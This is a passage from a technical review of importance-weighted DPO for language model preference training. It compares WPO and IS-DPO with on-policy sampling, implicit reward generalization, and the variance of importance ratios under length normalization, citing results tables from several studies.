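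- **Without weights**, the slope is 0.37. Because $\beta$ is small, this is enough to make the policy write 500 words 97% of the time. The average true reward drops from 2.0 to 0.08, and the implicit reward ranks nearly all of the policy's own pairs wrongly.
- **With importance ratios and a complete refit after each change of policy**, the slope jumps to −2.8, which makes the policy write almost nothing but 100-word responses. The next refit gives a slope of about +3. The policy swings between the two extremes and never settles.
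- **With importance ratios and small steps**, the slope settles near 0.02 and the average true reward is 2.08.

The last result is the best this family of policies allows. At that point the covariance of length and true reward equals $s$ times the variance of length, which is the condition for both the best-fitting line and the maximum of the RLHF objective. Yet the implicit reward ranks only 58% of the policy's own pairs correctly, so the weights have led to the best policy in the family without producing an accurate reward model.

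Real training also differs from a refit in that, in a single epoch, each pair contributes only once, with the weight it has at that moment. The final policy therefore keeps much of what it learned under earlier weights and is not guaranteed to be the best fit to its own current distribution.

### Weights in flexible models

A language model with billions of parameters is far more flexible than a straight line. If it can rank every training pair correctly, it doesn't have to fit some pairs worse to fit others better, so weighting the pairs may have little effect.

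Byrd and Lipton tested this on ordinary classification. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After enough epochs the effect largely vanished, and for most weights the results were indistinguishable from unweighted training. The same happened with the Adam optimizer, with 5% of the labels flipped, and with BERT, a language model fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases. Penalizing large parameters (L2 regularization) preserved part of the effect, but dropout, another regularizer, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication on toy data and images, reports consistent results.

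The reason lies in the shape of the logistic loss, which DPO also uses. Let $m$ be the margin, the amount by which the preferred response's reward exceeds the other's. For large $m$ the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ turns it into

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

A weight of 17 thus has the same effect as reducing the margin by 2.8. This matters a great deal at a margin of 1, but hardly at all once training has pushed margins to 100. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out the theory behind this fading effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. For linear models on separable data, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, whatever the weights.

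Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that weights lose their influence because of the exponential tail of the loss, not the flexibility of the model. They replaced this tail with one that decays as a power of the margin $m$, such as $1/m$. With a $1/m$ tail, a pair weighted 17 times as heavily as another has an equally large weighted gradient when its margin is about 4 times as large. This ratio stays fixed as the margins grow, so the weights keep their influence. On image datasets with distribution shift, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. IPO's squared loss also avoids the exponential tail, but this does not help a model that can hit every target margin exactly, because its loss is then zero under any weights.

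DPO training usually stops long before the weights' effect would fade. Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 epochs before BERT's predictions stabilized under the more extreme weights, whereas people normally fine-tune it for three or four. Even in the five-epoch runs of Zhou and colleagues, WPO and DPO moved further apart. So under the theory, weights can still affect DPO, but their effect depends on when training stops, which is not true of the classical correction. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about regularization, which partly restores the effect of weights by an amount that depends on parameters unrelated to the shift.

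Very small weights are a separate case. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples from one class had a lasting effect on the network's predictions, even when they reweighted the loss to compensate. IS-DPO's smallest weights effectively remove examples, whereas the effect of WPO's flatter weights would be more likely to fade over a long training run.

### How well implicit rewards generalize

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) measured the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward on unfamiliar data, though without weighting the training pairs. It compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which has an extra output layer that produces a score. The researchers trained both kinds from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on each of three preference datasets, then tested each model on held-out pairs from the dataset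 it was trained on and on five other datasets.

Neither the implicit nor the explicit reward model had a clear advantage on familiar data, where the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets, the explicit model won more than 90%. The implicit model was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points at worst. Both models lost much more accuracy than this when moving from familiar to unfamiliar data. For Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback, the implicit model's accuracy dropped from 74.8% to 62.0% and the explicit model's from 77.5% to 65.6%.

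One of their tests comes close to the situation that weighting should fix. They kept the UltraFeedback prompts, had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new responses, and used GPT-4 to label them. The implicit reward again did worse than the explicit one. But the reward models were based on Gemma-2B, so the responses did not come from the trained policy.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the gap. They trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using either UltraFeedback or a dataset of math problems.

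| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

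The implicit reward did worst when the topic stayed the same but the wording changed. In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that agree with a statement over four that disagree. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance.

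Razin and colleagues' explanation is that an implicit reward is tied to particular tokens. When training makes "yes" more likely, other words that fit the same place, such as "sure", have to become less likely because the probabilities add up to one, so the reward of a good answer that uses different words can fall. An explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation in which "yes" and "sure" are close together, so both scores rise. For one-token responses and fixed internal representations, they prove that the implicit reward never learns to rank tokens absent from the training data, and its accuracy on them stays at 50%.

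Weighting cannot remove this weakness, because it changes only how much a pair counts, and a step that favours "yes" still takes probability from "sure". Weighting could still help, though, because pairs that are likely under the policy tend to use the policy's own wording. If implicit rewards transfer poorly between wordings, what the model learns from those pairs should carry over best to what the policy writes. This would be a reason to favour likely pairs separate from the lookup-table and importance-ratio arguments, but Razin and colleagues did not test it.

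### What final quality can reveal

For language models, the claim that weighting corrects the reward is inferred from the quality of the final policy. Lin et al. and Razin et al. measured reward accuracy but did not vary the weights. Ackermann et al. compared DPO with WPO but reported win rates and gold scores, not how accurately either implicit reward ranks its policy's current responses. They also did not report that accuracy for their own reweighted reward model, except in the two-dimensional experiment.

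One of their ablations shows how uncertain the inference is. At each round, their full method reweights the reward model, measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, and resets the optimizer and the value function, PPO's running estimate of expected reward. In summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, standard PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. With the old reward model, the resets alone gave 60.0% and the new KL penalty alone gave 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. So most of the improvement came without correcting the reward. The remaining 1 to 4 points come from single runs, and the standard deviation between runs in the main experiments was 2 to 3 points.

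High final quality and high reward accuracy can also occur without each other. In the length example, the best available policy's implicit reward was right 58% of the time. Razin and colleagues showed the opposite case with a graph puzzle whose correct answers are routes that visit every point once and return to the start. Their implicit reward models recognized correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but could not generate any.

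A direct test would take little extra work with a gold reward model. One would train the same model with DPO and with weighted DPO, sample fresh pairs of responses from both policies at several checkpoints, and label them with the gold model. Each implicit reward should then rank the responses in both sets of pairs. Scoring each reward only on its own policy's pairs would mix up its accuracy with the difficulty of the pairs, since a policy whose responses are all alike produces pairs that are hard for any reward model to rank.

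## Reported gains compared with on-policy sampling

Anyone who can sample and label fresh pairs to test an implicit reward can also use them for DPO training. The current policy generates both responses in a fresh pair, and the label applies to those exact responses. Weighting offline pairs only approximates this. Sampling can also produce responses that no stored dataset contains, but the developer has to run generation and have a judge compare the results.

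Generating responses is slow because a language model writes one token at a time, but it can compute the probability of a stored response by processing all the tokens at once. In Ackermann and colleagues' timings for a 1-billion-parameter model on eight A100 processors, PPO took 507 minutes to generate and learn from 300,000 responses, mainly because of the generation. Computing importance weights for the 278,496 stored pairs took about 10 minutes. WPO avoids this extra step because DPO already computes the probabilities that WPO needs.

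Using a judge model to score the responses adds to the cost. For one of their datasets, Zhou and colleagues sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model they were training, added one from GPT-4 Turbo, and had GPT-4 Turbo score all six. With about 63,000 prompts, that comes to about 315,000 responses to generate locally and 378,000 to score. Developers can cut the cost by using an open reward model as the judge and by sampling a single batch from the starting model before training. Most studies still call such a batch "on-policy".

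### Online and offline training with the same loss

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) made an early controlled comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained language models with the IPO loss and varied only the source of the responses. Offline training used stored responses, while online training sampled responses from the current policy and used a preference model to label them. The preference model was trained on the same stored pairs, so online training had no additional human judgments.

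The four datasets covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four, measured with a gold preference model, and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. The difference in peaks was smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Tang and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters only for offline training, which makes the online advantage more convincing, but their comparison did not account for compute.

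Offline policies ranked pairs more accurately than online ones but wrote worse responses. Making the policies larger did not remove the gap. Generating the fixed dataset from a distribution close to the starting policy did help offline training. This supports the aim behind likelihood weights, although the experiments are from 2024 and did not include the strongest models of that time.

### WPO with offline, on-policy and hybrid data

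Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WPO on offline pairs from UltraFeedback, on-policy pairs of the model's own responses, and hybrid pairs drawn from its own responses and GPT-4 Turbo's. Hybrid data gave the best results for both models. Offline data worked slightly better than on-policy data for Mistral, but worse for Llama. They attribute this to the lower quality of Mistral's own responses, saying it learned to imitate mediocre answers. They concede that WPO does not fully close the gap to on-policy training.

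Their main results also include DPO on the hybrid data:

| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Offline data, DPO | 20.6% | 28.2% |
| Offline data, WPO | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| Hybrid data, DPO | 37.9% | 44.2% |
| Hybrid data, WPO | 42.0% | 45.8% |

Switching from offline to hybrid data added 17.3 points for Mistral and 16.0 for Llama, about three to five times as much as weighting the offline pairs. But the models' own samples weren't the only change. GPT-4 Turbo wrote one response in six and scored all of them. It also judged the benchmark, where its own answers are the baseline, so a model that learned to write more like GPT-4 Turbo would probably score higher for that reason alone. In a separate WPO run with Gemma-2-9B, the open reward model ArmoRM scored the responses, and the win rate reached 76.7%, compared with the repository's 56.0% for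 offline pairs. So a large gain from hybrid data doesn't require GPT-4 Turbo's labels, though this run still used its responses.

On hybrid data, weighting added 4.1 points for Mistral and 1.6 for Llama. With five runs per method, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.9 and 0.8, so only Mistral's gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. If weights correct for unlikely responses, they should matter less when more of the data comes from the model itself. Llama's gain shrank from 5.6 points to 1.6, but Mistral's did not shrink. On MT-Bench, WPO's win rate against DPO fell with hybrid data, from 60.1% to 56.4% for Mistral and from 58.1% to 54.8% for Llama.

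The scoring rules left some prompts without a usable pair. When Zhou and colleagues used the original UltraFeedback pairs for these prompts, WPO's win rate rose to 43.1% for Mistral and 48.6% for Llama. Offline pairs can therefore still be useful alongside newly sampled ones, at least for prompts that would otherwise go unused.

### Why the dispreferred response matters more for the weight

Using only the dispreferred response's weight worked about as well as using the product of both weights. Zhou and colleagues conclude from this that most of WPO's improvement comes from making the dispreferred response more on-policy.

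This is plausible given how DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses and raises that of preferred ones. Lowering the probability of a response that the policy rarely writes changes almost nothing in its output, yet the update may be as large as for a response it writes often. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. The derivative of a token's log probability with respect to its own score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This derivative is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.99 for one with probability 0.01. DPO therefore pushes about twice as hard on the score of the rare token, although there is hardly any probability left to remove. Giving improbable rejected responses a low weight prevents most of these wasted updates. For preferred responses, however, a low weight may suppress a better answer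 that the policy needs to learn.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) report that the quality of the preferred response matters more than that of the dispreferred one. They started from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned only on example answers, and used a reward model to sort five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt by quality. When the dispreferred response was always the worst, improving the preferred response from the "low" tier to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred response was always the best, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the quality of the dispreferred response varied.

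These findings are compatible because one concerns quality and the other likelihood. A dispreferred response can be of any quality and still be one the policy would write. Pan and colleagues also show what happens in an extreme case, where the preferred responses are fixed and every dispreferred response is a fresh sample from the current policy. Near the start of training, the DPO gradient is approximately

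$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The second average is again zero for on-policy samples. This leaves the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and the next term in the expansion adds a KL penalty. The reported results are consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached 37.6% and plain fine-tuning on the preferred responses reached 35.8%. On Open Assistant 2, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%.

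In this extreme case, the quality of the preferred responses largely limits what the model can learn. The result does not cover data in which a judge picks the worst of several samples. With such data, the second average is no longer zero, and the downward push trains the model to avoid some of its own tendencies.

### Weighted DPO beside reinforcement learning

Ackermann and colleagues tested weighting and online training on the same prompts and labelled pairs. Each starting model generated its own pairs. A gold reward model labelled them and later evaluated the results.

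| Task and model | Start | DPO | WPO | PPO | Corrected reward model, 2 rounds | Corrected reward model, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia-1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
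| Chat, Pythia-1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

*Win rates in percent against the reference answers. The 6.9-billion-parameter model used GRPO in place of PPO. The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs.*

WPO beat DPO in three comparisons and lost in three, with an average gain of 0.1 points. In the only setting with repeated runs, WPO's lead was 3.3 points, with standard deviations of 0.7 points for DPO and 2.2 for WPO. This is some evidence of a gain for that model. The other five differences are no larger than a change of random seed might produce. WPO also had little to correct here, since the pairs were on-policy when training began.

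Plain online training had an equally mixed record, with PPO or GRPO beating DPO in three settings and losing in three, including by 17.5 points with Pythia-2.8B. Tuning may explain part of this, since Ackermann and colleagues chose $\beta$ for DPO and WPO from four values but kept PPO's default for the Pythia-1B and 2.8B models even after a later test found a better one. With three rounds of the corrected reward model, online training beat DPO in every setting, by 12.9 points on average. Most of this advantage probably comes from online training with a KL penalty that follows the latest policy, since that penalty accounted for most of the improvement over PPO in their ablation.

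Fresh responses also need good labels. Ackermann and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt from the trained policy and grouped them by meaning. They labelled a response from the largest group as preferred, without using a judge, and retrained the reward model on the resulting pairs. This baseline did worse than PPO in three of the four settings they tested.

In summarization tests with Pythia-1B, DPO and WPO did better than the online methods when there were few labelled pairs, but worse when there were many. This is probably because online training relies on the reward model to judge new responses, and a reward model trained on few pairs makes more mistakes. A developer with few labels may therefore gain little from sampling unless a strong judge is already available.

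### Which models benefit from their own responses

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds of DPO, using every combination of offline and on-policy data. The offline pairs were UltraFeedback responses. PairRM, a small model that compares two answers, labelled both kinds of data, so the preference standard was the same.

| Data in round 1, round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
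|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Offline | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Offline, offline | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Offline, on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, offline | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

*Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. Zephyr-7B is a Mistral model fine-tuned on example answers, and Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters.*

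Llama gained more from its own responses than from offline data in both rounds. Zephyr gained more from offline data at first, but after one offline round its own responses became far more useful. Phi-2 gained little from either. Sun and colleagues explain these results by proposing two stages, in which a weak model first needs diverse examples of what people prefer and a stronger one then needs high-quality responses similar to its own.

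The test for a model's stage uses PairRM to compare the model's responses with the offline ones, and on-policy data is recommended if the model's responses win more than half the comparisons. Before training, the win rate was 62% for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, which correctly predicted the better data for the first round. The test also matched the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, though both models had very low win rates throughout. It failed for Zephyr after an on-policy round, when the model's responses won 58% of comparisons but offline data still helped more. The simplest reading is that a model benefits from its own responses once they are better than the ones in the dataset.

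The Mistral results are hard to explain if weights help by simulating on-policy training. For Zephyr, on-policy data did worse than offline data by 7 points in the first round, and Zhou and colleagues also found a slight disadvantage for a closely related Mistral model. Yet likelihood weights improved the same Mistral model's offline training by 3.8 points. If the weights worked only by making offline data more like on-policy data, they should have hurt or done nothing. A better explanation is that they keep the stronger models' responses, which fresh sampling replaces entirely, and mainly reduce the influence of pairs that are very unlikely under the policy.

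### Mixing sources and filtering by likelihood

The gain from on-policy data also depends on the type of task. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-SFT on the same number of preference pairs, which were all offline, all on-policy, or half of each. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama's win rate with on-policy data was 5.7 points higher than with offline data on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding prompts, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations. These differences are uncertain because each category covers only part of the benchmark's 805 prompts.

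On-policy and offline data gave overall benchmark scores less than a point apart for both models, whether the prompts came from UltraFeedback or the HelpSteer2 dataset. The even mixture beat the better single source by 1.5 to 5.9 points. Greater variety alone does not seem to explain this gain. When Li and Khashabi raised the sampling temperature to make the model's own responses more varied, quality fell and the win rate did not improve.

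They also tested something close to all-or-nothing likelihood weighting by keeping between 10% and 50% of the UltraFeedback pairs, selected by the total log probability of both responses under the starting model. Selecting pairs by total reward model score instead did better at every size except 50%. This suggests that likelihood is a poor substitute for quality when a developer has to discard data. The result is less informative about WPO, which keeps every pair and normalizes for length, whereas a sum of log probabilities strongly favours short responses.

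Adding on-policy responses didn't make up for poor preferred responses when Pan and colleagues mixed on-policy dispreferred responses into 10% of their UltraFeedback data. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with high-quality preferred responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. Using 20% on-policy data did no better in either case. The gain with poor responses may be only 1.0 point, because the 25.8% baseline matches the paper's result for its "low" tier, while the average quality score listed beside it belongs to the "medium" tier, which reached 26.7%.

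The large gain from a small on-policy share fits the finding from the one-sided weights that the useful responses are the dispreferred ones that the policy is likely to generate. It also suggests a compromise that needs little compute, since sampling for a tenth of the prompts takes about a tenth as much compute as sampling for all of them.

### Weighting data that are already close to the policy

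In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to combine a strong model's quality with the policy's own style by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write the first few tokens of each response and the policy complete it. They measured how close responses were to the policy using WPO's aligned weight, which is meant to average about 1 for the policy's own samples. The averages for those samples were close to that, at 0.91 for Gemma-2-9B and 1.01 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Qwen's responses averaged 0.54 for Gemma and 0.60 for Llama, and the completed responses averaged 0.90 and 0.89.

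With plain DPO and UltraFeedback prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 win rates were:

| Data | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, from Qwen | 46.9% | 65.8% |
| On-policy | 48.1% | 68.4% |
| Started by Qwen, completed by the policy | 50.6% | 71.9% |

Real on-policy data were only 1.2 and 2.6 points better than Qwen's responses. The choice of offline source mattered more. Gemma's win rate was 57.2% when trained on responses from Athene-70B, another strong model, which was 8.6 points lower than when trained on Qwen's. The completed responses may have done better partly because of tuning, since Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and prefix length for their own method but took the on-policy settings from earlier work.

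Their WPO results provide an outside test of weighting, and they differ sharply between the two models. On the completed responses, WPO raised Gemma's win rate from 71.9% to 73.1% but lowered Llama's from 50.6% to 37.4%. Llama also did badly with WPO on hybrid data, reaching 36.1%, compared with 48.1% with DPO on its own responses. The researchers suspect that Llama lost earlier abilities during WPO training. Zhou and colleagues saw a small gain with the same Llama model on their own hybrid data, so WPO does not always fail on this model. Differences in the data, learning rate or implementation could be responsible, but no experiment has tested them separately.

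Gemma's results better support the case for weighting. Wang and colleagues also had Gemma paraphrase Qwen's answers, which gave responses with an average weight of 0.68. On these, WPO raised the win rate by 7.3 points, from 68.4% to 75.7%. On the completed responses, which had an average weight of 0.90, the gain was 1.2 points. The gains were closer on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, at 4.1 and 2.9 points respectively. Weighting therefore helped more when the data were further from the policy, as its advocates would predict, though these results come from one model with one run per setting.

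### Weighting gains and on-policy gains side by side

| Study and model | Gain from weighting | Gain from using the model's own samples | Shared by the two comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Mistral-7B | +3.8 | +17.3 (hybrid) | Model, final judge, most prompts |
| Zhou and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | +5.6 | +16.0 (hybrid) | Model, final judge, most prompts |
| Ackermann and colleagues, Pythia-1B, summaries | +3.3 | +19.2 (PPO) | Model, prompts, labelled pairs, judge |
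| Ackermann and colleagues, mean of six settings | +0.1 | +1.4 (PPO or GRPO) | Model, prompts, labelled pairs, judge |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | −13.2 (completed responses) | +1.2 | Model, prompts, judge |
| Wang and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | +1.2 (completed), +7.3 (rewritten) | +2.6 | Model, prompts, judge |
| Sun and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, first round | Not tested | +6.3 | – |
| Sun and colleagues, Zephyr-7B, first round | Not tested | −7.1 | – |
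| Li and Khashabi, Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Not tested | −0.6 (+1.5 for half of each) | – |
| Li and Khashabi, Tulu-3-8B, UltraFeedback | Not tested | +0.9 (+6.4 for half of each) | – |

*Differences in win rate, in percentage points. Gains from the model's own samples are relative to DPO on offline pairs. For Ackermann and colleagues, the offline pairs came from the starting model itself.*

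Only Ackermann and colleagues compared weighting with on-policy sampling using the same model, prompts, original labels and judge. But their sampling method, PPO, differs from DPO in its loss and its separate reward model, so the 19.2-point difference can't be attributed to fresh samples alone. Zhou and colleagues kept the DPO loss but changed the labels and added responses from GPT-4 Turbo. Wang and colleagues used the same model, prompts and judge, but measured the gain from weighting on data that the policy had partly or wholly generated.

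Comparisons between studies are even less controlled. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 33.8% with WPO on offline data and 34.0% after one on-policy round with PairRM's labels. DPO on the model's own responses reached 48.1% with ArmoRM's labels, so the first two scores don't show that weighting can generally match fresh sampling. These runs used different training settings, so the judge may not account for the whole difference, but the value of fresh samples depends on more than their likelihood under the policy.

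Wang and colleagues trained DPO on Qwen's responses and on the policy's own, with the same prompts and reward model, but report no WPO run on Qwen's responses. Adding just that one run per model would allow a cleaner comparison. Weighting should have the most to correct in Qwen's responses, where the average weights are 0.54 and 0.60.

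## Whether variance limits the weights in DPO

Weighting is most needed when the data source is far from the policy, but that is also when the weights vary most from pair to pair. If a few pairs have most of the total weight, the policy learns mostly from those pairs and the rest of the dataset has little effect.

*Effective sample size* measures this loss. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), which deals with reinforcement learning on slightly outdated samples, defines it for $n$ weights as

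$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(w_1+\dots+w_n)^2}{w_1^2+\dots+w_n^2}$$

Four equal weights give an effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ of 4, while weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give $13^2/103\approx1.6$. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change $n_{\text{eff}}$. If the weights are only weakly correlated with the gradients, a weighted gradient is about as noisy as the plain average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ on-policy samples.

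Exact importance ratios $w$ average 1 over the data source's samples, so the usable fraction of a large dataset is $1/(1+\text{Var}(w))$, the form given in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This equals $1/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, so the usable fraction shrinks as the average squared ratio grows.

### How the ratio spreads out with length

A response's importance ratio is the product of its token ratios, so its logarithm is a sum. Suppose the token log ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, which means that a typical token is about 20% more or less probable under the policy than under the data source. Variances of independent terms add up. For a pair of 300-token responses, the log ratio has a variance of

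$$600\times0.2^2=24$$

and a standard deviation of 4.9. Two pairs one standard deviation apart differ in weight by a factor of about 134.

A sum of this many terms is roughly normal, so the ratio is roughly lognormal. Because the ratios average 1, the mean log ratio is −12 and the average squared ratio is $e^{24}$. The usable fraction is $e^{-24}$, or about $4\times10^{-11}$, so it would take about 26 billion weighted pairs to match the precision of one fresh pair.

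The loss is exponential in length because each token multiplies the average squared ratio by $e^{0.04}$, about 1.04. *The Cost of Mismatch* (2026) derives the same kind of growth for policies in reinforcement learning and treats it as a tradeoff between removing bias and controlling variance.

In an actual dataset, the effective sample size cannot fall below 1. With 63,000 pairs of this kind, it would typically be about five, and the heaviest pair would often carry a third or more of the total weight. Even five is too high, because the value $e^{24}$ comes mainly from pairs with log ratios near 36, almost ten standard deviations above the mean, and no dataset of this size contains such a pair.

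A deviation of 0.2 per token is high for recent samples and probably low for a DPO policy late in training. In *EPIC*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning, making eight updates on each batch of responses. At the median training step, the log ratio accumulated up to a given token had an average size of about 0.7. The responses were about 9,000 tokens long, so this corresponds to a deviation of about 0.014 per token if tokens are independent.

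The summarization experiments of Nguyen and colleagues are at the other end. IS-DPO's root KL of about 5.5 at $\beta=0.01$ means a KL divergence of about 30 per response. A general inequality turns this into a limit on the usable fraction. Averaging the squared ratio over the source's samples is the same as averaging the ratio over the policy's samples, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average:

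$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w^2]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w]\ge e^{\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log w]}=e^{\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)}$$

The divergences of the two responses in a pair add up to 60. Even if the reference policy had generated all the data, the usable fraction without a cap would be at most $e^{-60}$, about $10^{-26}$, whatever the shape of the distribution. IS-DPO can't work with exact ratios this far from the reference policy.

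Real ratios also have heavier tails than the lognormal formula assumes. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on arithmetic puzzles while an outdated copy of the model generated the answers. They weighted each token by its own ratio, truncated at 2. The Gaussian formula predicted that the usable fraction would fall below one half at step 14. It actually did so at step 11, when the weighted run also began to differ from on-policy training by more than two on-policy runs differ from each other.

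In their experiments with the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, an imperfect correction recovered part of the accuracy lost by training on outdated answers. After 40 steps, test accuracy was 0.2% without any correction, 20.9% with truncated ratios, and 46.5% with on-policy training. As a remedy, they update the copy that generates the answers whenever the usable fraction drops below one half. DPO on a fixed dataset can't do this because the remedy requires fresh samples.

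### Length normalization as tempering

Averaging the log ratio over tokens instead of summing it raises the ratio to the power $1/n$, where $n$ is the response's length. Statisticians call such a power, between 0 and 1, a tempering exponent. For two 300-token responses the exponent is 1/300, which divides the variance of the pair's log ratio by $300^2$, reducing it to about 0.0003, and makes nearly all the pairs usable.

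The correction almost disappears as well. A pair whose log ratio is two standard deviations above the mean should count about 18,000 times as much as a pair at the mean. After length normalization it counts 1.03 times as much. *ReSPO* (2026) describes the effect as tempering toward the data source. For responses of a fixed length, the weighted data follow a distribution proportional to

$$\mu(y\mid x)^{1-1/n}\;\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/n}$$

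so the policy's influence shrinks as responses get longer.

A smaller exponent leaves more of the data usable but shifts it less toward the policy. In the 300-token example, an exponent of $\eta$ leaves a fraction $e^{-24\eta^2}$ of the data usable and moves the average log ratio of the weighted data a fraction $\eta$ of the way from the source's value to the policy's.

| Exponent | Share of the shift corrected | Usable fraction of the pairs |
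|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact ratio) | 100% | 0.000000004% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 79% |
| 1/300 (length normalization) | 0.3% | 99.97% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 99.998% |

The correction grows in proportion to the exponent, while the variance of the log weights grows with its square. A modest exponent therefore adds little variance relative to the correction it provides, and length normalization removes far more of the correction than is needed to control the variance.

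This example assumes that token deviations are independent, so they largely cancel when averaged, but a consistent difference would remain. A response whose tokens all have a log ratio 0.5 lower than those in another response still has a 39% lower normalized weight. Length normalization removes most of the accidental variation between responses but keeps differences that run through the whole text, such as an unfamiliar style. WPO's weights can therefore vary considerably in practice even though they use the same exponent on the likelihood.

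Normalization also treats responses of different lengths alike when their exact ratios are very different. Suppose the average log ratio is −0.02 per token. A 50-token response then has an exact ratio of 0.37 and a 500-token response one of 0.00005, yet both have a normalized ratio of 0.98. *VESPO* (2026) criticizes an online training method for this reason and replaces the exponent with a function of the full ratio $W$,

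$$W^{c_1}\,e^{c_2(1-W)}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The exponential term suppresses very large ratios at every length, which also introduces bias.

Experiments give only weak support for either choice. In an *EPIC* ablation, Li and colleagues compared length-normalized ratios with cumulative ones, both with clipping. The normalized version scored 33.3% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and the cumulative version scored 31.3%. The normalized version also had a smaller maximum gradient norm, 1.73 compared with 2.00. But the competition has only 30 problems, so the two-point difference in scores could easily be noise.

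### The exponent and mixture of Ackermann and colleagues

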